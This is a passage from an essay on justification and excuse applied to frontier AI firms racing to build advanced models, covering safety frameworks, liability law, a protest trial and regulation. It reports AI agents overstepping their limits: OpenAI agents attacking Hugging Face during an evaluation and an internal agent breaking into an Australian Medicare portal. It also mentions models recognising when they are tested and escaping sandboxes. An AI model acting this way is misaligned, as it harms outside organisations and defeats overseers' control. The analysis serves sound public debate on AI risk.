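When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it also wrote that some safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting models against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". This would be a good excuse for failing to install the protection, but not for building a model that needs it, unless the firm also had no choice about building the model. Under the old policy, a firm that could not make a model safe was supposed to pause.

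A firm that pleads an excuse has to admit that it should have acted differently, and AI firms mostly don't. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If pausing is undesirable, the firm is right to continue and needs no excuse, but if it is only infeasible, the firm may be doing wrong under pressure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, praises commercial competition because it "drives progress" and gives people choice. That is a reason to take part in a race, and it is in tension with the claim that the race compels the firm to do so.

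Amodei (2026) comes closest to an admission in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September. He writes that building AI too fast is "reckless" and that firms must improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons. AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, without being asked. He fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

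Amodei proposes three steps. Firms would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries and their firms would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first, because the other two depend on other people. Read as a defence, Amodei's essay comes close to saying that the industry is moving too fast and that one firm can't fix this alone. But he does not say that Anthropic did wrong by keeping up, and he argues that holding back would hand the technology to authoritarian powers, which is a claim of lesser evil.

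The defence that the firm makes no difference is weaker than lesser evil, though people easily confuse the two. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The conditions were that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

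These conditions require more than doing what rivals do, but a step that leaves the overall risk the same does not prevent a greater harm. If joining the race left the risk at 13%, the firm would have no lesser-evil defence. It would be like a getaway driver who says the robbers would have found somebody else. OpenAI would also have to argue that its product's benefits are worth the danger it adds. The clause may not last. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026.

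### "We reasonably judged it safe"

Firms also argue that their systems are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a series of claims about misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The company judges that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". If it did exist, the company thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a review that a model must pass before each new stage of use.

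If these judgments are right and the benefits outweigh the small remaining risk, the firm may be justified. The defence becomes an excuse, or at least a disputed justification, only if the firm was wrong.

One of the ten firms joins the race because it calculates that joining will lower the risk to 12%, but joining raises it to 14%. Perhaps its published research helps careless rivals more than anyone could have foreseen. Joining then adds 100,000 expected deaths instead of preventing 100,000. If the firm's analysis was reasonable, the *Model Penal Code* would treat the act as justified, while Robinson, Fletcher and Gardner would at most excuse it, as they would the soldier who shot a harmless motorist. If the firm would have arrived at 14% by reading the available evidence carefully, its mistake was unreasonable and most theorists would deny it even an excuse.

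A firm in this position also has special reason to distrust its own estimate, because it makes money if the answer is 12% and loses money if the answer is 14%. When several firms decide separately, they face a further problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that joining would raise the risk and that eight firms study the question honestly, each with a 25% chance of wrongly concluding that joining would lower it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one firm makes this mistake and joins is about 90% (1 − 0.75⁸). A reasonable firm should therefore ask why others with similar evidence stayed out, and let outsiders check its figures.

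Known uncertainty limits the plea of mistake. The August risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic has also written that evaluation methods are not yet good enough to settle whether some models have passed its danger thresholds, and that it applied the stricter safeguards in those cases. This candour is to its credit, but someone who knows that her tests may be wrong and goes ahead has knowingly taken the risk. She cannot plead that she was mistaken about it, so she needs a justification, as the engineer did.

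The plea is also harder to make a second time. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that the Hugging Face attack showed why it should not rely only on "sandboxing", the practice of confining a model to an isolated computer system. If one of its models escaped from a sandbox again because nothing else was in place to stop it, the company could not claim surprise. OpenAI had already concluded in *Path to Astra*, from September, that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, and that it needed stronger safeguards. Amodei writes that every company at the frontier should act as though the attack had happened to it. If that is the standard of the role, Anthropic and OpenAI's other rivals have had the same warning.

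## What follows if an AI firm is excused but not justified

One firm in the ten-way race joined because it had reasonably calculated that joining would lower the chance of catastrophe from 13% to 12%. In fact, joining raised it to 14%. Robinson, Fletcher and Gardner would at most excuse this firm. Suppose they are right, and compare it with a justified firm, which made the same calculation equally carefully and did lower the risk. Neither firm is to blame, but the mistaken one has made a catastrophe more likely, and this difference affects what other people may do about each of them.

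### Stopping the firm

A regulator that orders the mistaken firm out of the race lowers the risk from 14% to 13%. To defend the order, it has to show that the firm's work makes everyone less safe, but it need not show that the firm was careless or dishonest. Aviation authorities likewise ground aircraft for design faults that nobody could have foreseen. The European Union's AI Act (2024) similarly separates danger from fault. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, without finding the provider at fault. Under Article 101, it may fine a provider only if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules or ignored such a request.

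A regulator who knew the figures should not order only the justified firm to stop, because that would raise the risk from 12% to 13%. But stopping all ten firms would lower the risk to 2%, and the justified firm could not fairly complain about that, because it was justified in joining only while the others carried on.

In practice, the regulator won't know whether the right figure is 12% or 14%. If it thinks these equally likely, it should expect a 13% risk whether or not the firm joins. It would then be reasonable to make the firm show its calculation to outsiders before continuing, since the firm chose to run the risk and holds most of the evidence. If the outsiders find the error and explain it, the firm loses its excuse for continuing, because its mistake is no longer reasonable.

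### Staff, investors and suppliers

People who help the justified firm normally share its justification, but those who help the mistaken firm each need their own excuse. Many will have one. An investor who read the firm's analysis and had no reason to doubt it has made the same reasonable mistake as the directors. A chip supplier may also have relied on that analysis.

The directors' ignorance does not excuse an engineer at the firm who has worked out that its published research is helping careless rivals and that the true figure is 14%. She should start by telling the directors, because they will either show her that she is wrong or lose their own excuse. If they ignore her, she should refuse to do the work unless she has some excuse for continuing. Staff at the justified firm may also refuse, since a justified act is only permissible, so nobody has to help with it, but they do nothing wrong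 by staying.

An engineer at the firm may say that somebody less careful would take her job. This argument is better for her than for a firm that merely matches its rivals, because she may be able to make the work safer from inside. But it works only if she is doing that, not just intending to.

She could also report the danger to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) protects certain safety staff who do this if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They don't have to show that the developer was at fault, which seems right, because the authorities need to know about the danger whether or not anyone is to blame. Reporting can be useful even at the justified firm, since someone outside it should check the 12% figure. Publishing the firm's methods online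 would be harder to defend, because careless rivals could use them.

In July 2026, staff at several AI firms signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that more than 1,000 researchers signed a warning, apparently the same letter, that AI could advance faster than researchers' ability to understand or control it.

Signing such a letter and going back to work the next morning isn't hypocritical if the signatories' firms are justified, because the signatories are doing permissible work while asking for an agreement that would make it unnecessary. If their firms are only excused, the letter makes the signatories' position worse, since they can hardly claim that they didn't know about the danger. It also makes things harder for their employers, because a firm that hears a general warning from its own researchers should check its figures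 again, even though the warning doesn't prove that a particular calculation is wrong.

### The blockade of OpenAI's offices

Some people outside the firms have tried to stop the work themselves. On 22 February 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), the police told them they could continue protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away, but they refused to move.

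One of the protesters, a retired teacher called Wynd Kaufmyn, stood trial. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported when the trial began that her lawyer planned to argue necessity. The jury convicted her of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other offences, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). She received two weeks in jail. In Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026), her lawyer says that the judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on free speech grounds.

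It is unclear what became of the necessity defence. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn. NDTV reports that David Krueger, another AI researcher, who supports her, said the jury rejected the defence. The prosecutor's statement does not mention the defence, and it is uncertain whether the judge instructed the jury on it.

Kaufmyn argues that she broke the law to prevent a greater harm, just as the firms argue that they run a risk to prevent a greater one. But her defence would be weak even if OpenAI had no justification. California's standard jury instruction on necessity requires an emergency and the lack of an adequate legal alternative. Blocking one door for a while would hardly change the chance of a catastrophe, and the protesters could have made their case from the sidewalk. A jury could therefore convict her without forming an opinion about OpenAI, so the verdict is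 not evidence that the company's work is justified.

### Why this does not permit violence

At a press conference before the trial, Krueger said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", in Gazetteer SF's report. He was calling for non-violent action, but people may use force against a gunman, and on the usual view they may resist an act that is only excused. It might seem to follow that they may attack the mistaken firm. It doesn't, even for someone who is certain that the firm has raised the risk:

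1. The danger comes from the work of thousands of people at ten firms. Hurting some of them would not remove it, and force that can't avert a danger is not necessary.
2. Closing the whole firm would reduce the risk only from 14% to 13%. An attack would probably not achieve even that. The firm could carry on elsewhere, with more secrecy and less outside checking, which might raise the risk.
3. There are regulators, courts and legislatures to appeal to, and staff can refuse to work or report what they know. These methods may be slow, but there is time to use them.
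4. Most of the people in the building did not make the decision, and many reasonably believe that they are making AI safer. They have done little or nothing to lose their protection against being harmed.
5. The attacker would be acting alone on an estimate that experts dispute. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because the more people consider violence, the likelier it is that one of them will wrongly conclude that it would help.

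Only the fourth step depends on what people at the firm believe, and the other steps are enough without it. Violence against a firm that has no excuse is therefore just as wrong. An engineer whose job includes shutting down a dangerous training run may do so, but she is using her authority rather than force.

### Who should pay

If the mistaken firm's system injures people, the firm's excuse is a poor reason to leave them with the loss. They had a right not to be injured, and the firm ran the risk for profit. The justified firm may owe compensation too, but it has a better case for sharing the cost with the public, because it made everyone safer by joining the race and the mistaken firm did not. The public might fairly contribute, as the valley's residents might contribute to compensation for the camper's family.

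American negligence law often gives a different answer. The victim normally has to prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care, and the mistaken firm did take it. It would not have to pay, because it was not negligent, even though tort law recognises few excuses as such. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Firms would then have to pay for the harm they caused, however careful they had been.

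The European Union has moved in this direction with its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective product without proof of fault. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the victim shows that this is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

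One defence in the directive is close to an excuse. Manufacturers are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may withhold this defence in some cases. A firm that reasonably overlooked a published result would still be liable. But if nobody yet has a reliable way to detect hidden misalignment, the defence may protect firms in the cases people fear most.

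Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company or government agency whose systems an AI agent has damaged must seek compensation under another law. The directive also does not seem to cover a model that a firm is still testing internally, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### When the firm cannot pay

The amounts involved in a catastrophe make even a perfect liability rule inadequate. Suppose that the proper compensation for a death is $2 million and that the mistaken firm could pay out $1 trillion:

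- Compensation for 10 million deaths: 10 million × $2 million = $20 trillion
- Expected harm that the firm adds: 0.01 × $20 trillion = $200 billion
- The most it can expect to pay for that harm: 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The firm would bear at most one-twentieth of the expected harm it adds, and probably less. Much of an AI company's value lies in its future profits, which the catastrophe might destroy. Nobody would pay anything if there were no survivors. The firm also added to the risk by helping its rivals, and if a rival's system caused the catastrophe, the survivors would sue the rival.

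Weil proposes making firms pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes an accident that a court can compensate, and the same behaviour could have caused a disaster too large to insure, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, even if nobody had been malicious or reckless. Suppose the mistaken firm's systems will cause 100 such accidents while they also pose the risk of catastrophe. To charge the firm for the missing $190 billion, courts would have to add an average of $1.9 billion to each award. Weil would also require firms to carry liability insurance so that they could pay large awards.

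This would give firms a strong incentive to be careful, but only if smaller accidents come before a disaster. A system that behaves well until it causes a disaster would never lead to an award. Juries would also have to estimate a danger about which experts disagree widely. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't parties to the case. It is therefore doubtful that a jury could use them to make a firm pay for deaths that haven't happened.

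The name "punitive damages" is also misleading if the firm is excused. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, and an award publicly signals that the defendant behaved badly. Weil's proposal is closer to a price for creating risk, or what Feinberg would have called a penalty. A legislature could collect the same money through a levy on dangerous models without suggesting that anyone was to blame.

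A levy or a punitive award would still not compensate most of the people the firm endangers, because the money would go to the state or to the victims of smaller accidents. The case for stopping a firm before a disaster is stronger the less it could pay afterward.

### "Not good enough"

The public can fairly say that the mistaken firm should not have joined the race and that no other firm should copy it, but it cannot fairly call the firm reckless or greedy. The public has no grounds to condemn the justified firm, though it may still regret any deaths. These distinctions are easy to draw for an invented firm, but a real company has usually done several things and may have an excuse for only some of them.

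OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website is an example. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based partly on documents released to parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

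The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It waited until 10 September to tell the agency that runs Medicare, when it wrote to an email address meant for security tips from the public.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the access was unauthorised and apologised for it. It also said that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In Austin's terms, this is an excuse rather than a justification.

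The strength of OpenAI's excuse depends on the precautions it took. The breach happened about three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the company did not yet have that warning. But the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and someone at the company must have decided to let it use the internet without them. The Australian government commissioned a review of the incident but has published only the recommendations, so the public can't tell whether a careful developer would have done the same in June.

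The delay is harder to excuse. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company's response "was not good enough" and it should have told those affected much sooner. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first and that the situation was new, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

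AI firms mostly avoid such admissions when they defend the race itself. But the explanation is weak. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the breach, when it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. The situation was also less new in August than it would have been in June, because by then the company had dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would notify the authorities within days. Although he was describing a hypothetical case, his answer suggests that OpenAI's rivals don't think a month is reasonable.

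In a statement of 10 November, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Australian ministers called the incident "unacceptable" and the disclosure "inadequate". An incident can be unacceptable even if the company took every reasonable precaution, but calling the disclosure inadequate criticises a choice OpenAI made. The ministers therefore condemned about the right things. The government was slow too, since nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the day the prime minister's office heard about it, but that does not excuse the company's own delay.

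No court has judged OpenAI's conduct. Australia's deputy prime minister said in September that the incident raised questions about whether the company had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police later told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that the agent broke no current law. But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not answer directly when journalists asked him about that, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

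OpenAI is therefore in a legal position more like that of the diplomat who punched a waiter than that of someone a jury has acquitted. It has not been tried, so whether it committed an offence remains open. As of early December 2026, no one had reported any payment of compensation.

### A duty to prevent and a duty to report

The review made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. One was to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company responsible for developing an AI model would commit this offence if the model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence would work much like the British law on bribery.

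Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". If he meant that ignorance should never be a defence, the proposed offence would not go that far. A company that had taken reasonable steps could still say it did not know, and would be acquitted.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to face criminal liability, because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. He may be right about the fines, but excuses are personal, so a court would have to ask what each executive knew and could have done. It might find that a particular director had an excuse even though the company did not.

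The government also plans to make companies report incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome this and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify. The review suggested legal protection for those who report promptly. This would give up some condemnation in exchange for information, which seems worthwhile. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. But the protection should cover what a company discloses without excusing the breach itself.

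### Using the excuse again

By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents in which its agents did things that nobody had intended, according to Information Age. The number alone doesn't prove that the company is using the same excuse repeatedly, though it may look that way. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and may have found many of the other incidents in the same way. If all of them happened before it had any warning, they resulted from a single mistake. Any that happened after July are much harder to excuse. The excuse depends on when each agent acted, not when the company found out, so a firm that wants people to accept its excuse should publish the date of each incident.

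The scale of the testing weakens even the first excuse. OpenAI's search covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. If each run had only a one-in-100-million chance of breaking into somebody's computer system, a billion runs would produce ten break-ins on average. At that rate, the company could have predicted a breach of some kind, though not the breach of the Medicare portal. To defend running so many tests with those safeguards, it would need a justification.

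A firm that wrongly believed staying in the race was safer might likewise learn of its error, find a different reason to believe the same thing, and be wrong again. After two or three reasonable mistakes, all in its own favour, it ought to trust its estimates less, and people should be slower to excuse the next one. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned its lesson about giving early notice. If so, the company has no excuse for making anyone wait a month again.

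The rule against private violence protects all firms alike, but in other respects their positions differ:

| | Justified firm | Excused firm | Inexcusable firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third parties | Regulators should not stop it alone but may stop the whole industry. Staff, investors and suppliers may help it | Regulators may stop it without showing that it is to blame. Anyone who helps it needs an excuse of their own | Regulators may stop it and punish it. Anyone who helps it needs an excuse of their own |
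| Compensation | It may owe compensation but can ask those who benefited to share the cost | It owes compensation, though negligence law may not enforce this | It owes compensation, and courts may add punitive damages if it was malicious or reckless |
| Condemnation | The public may regret the harm but should condemn neither the act nor the firm | The public may condemn the act but not the firm | The public may condemn both the act and the firm |
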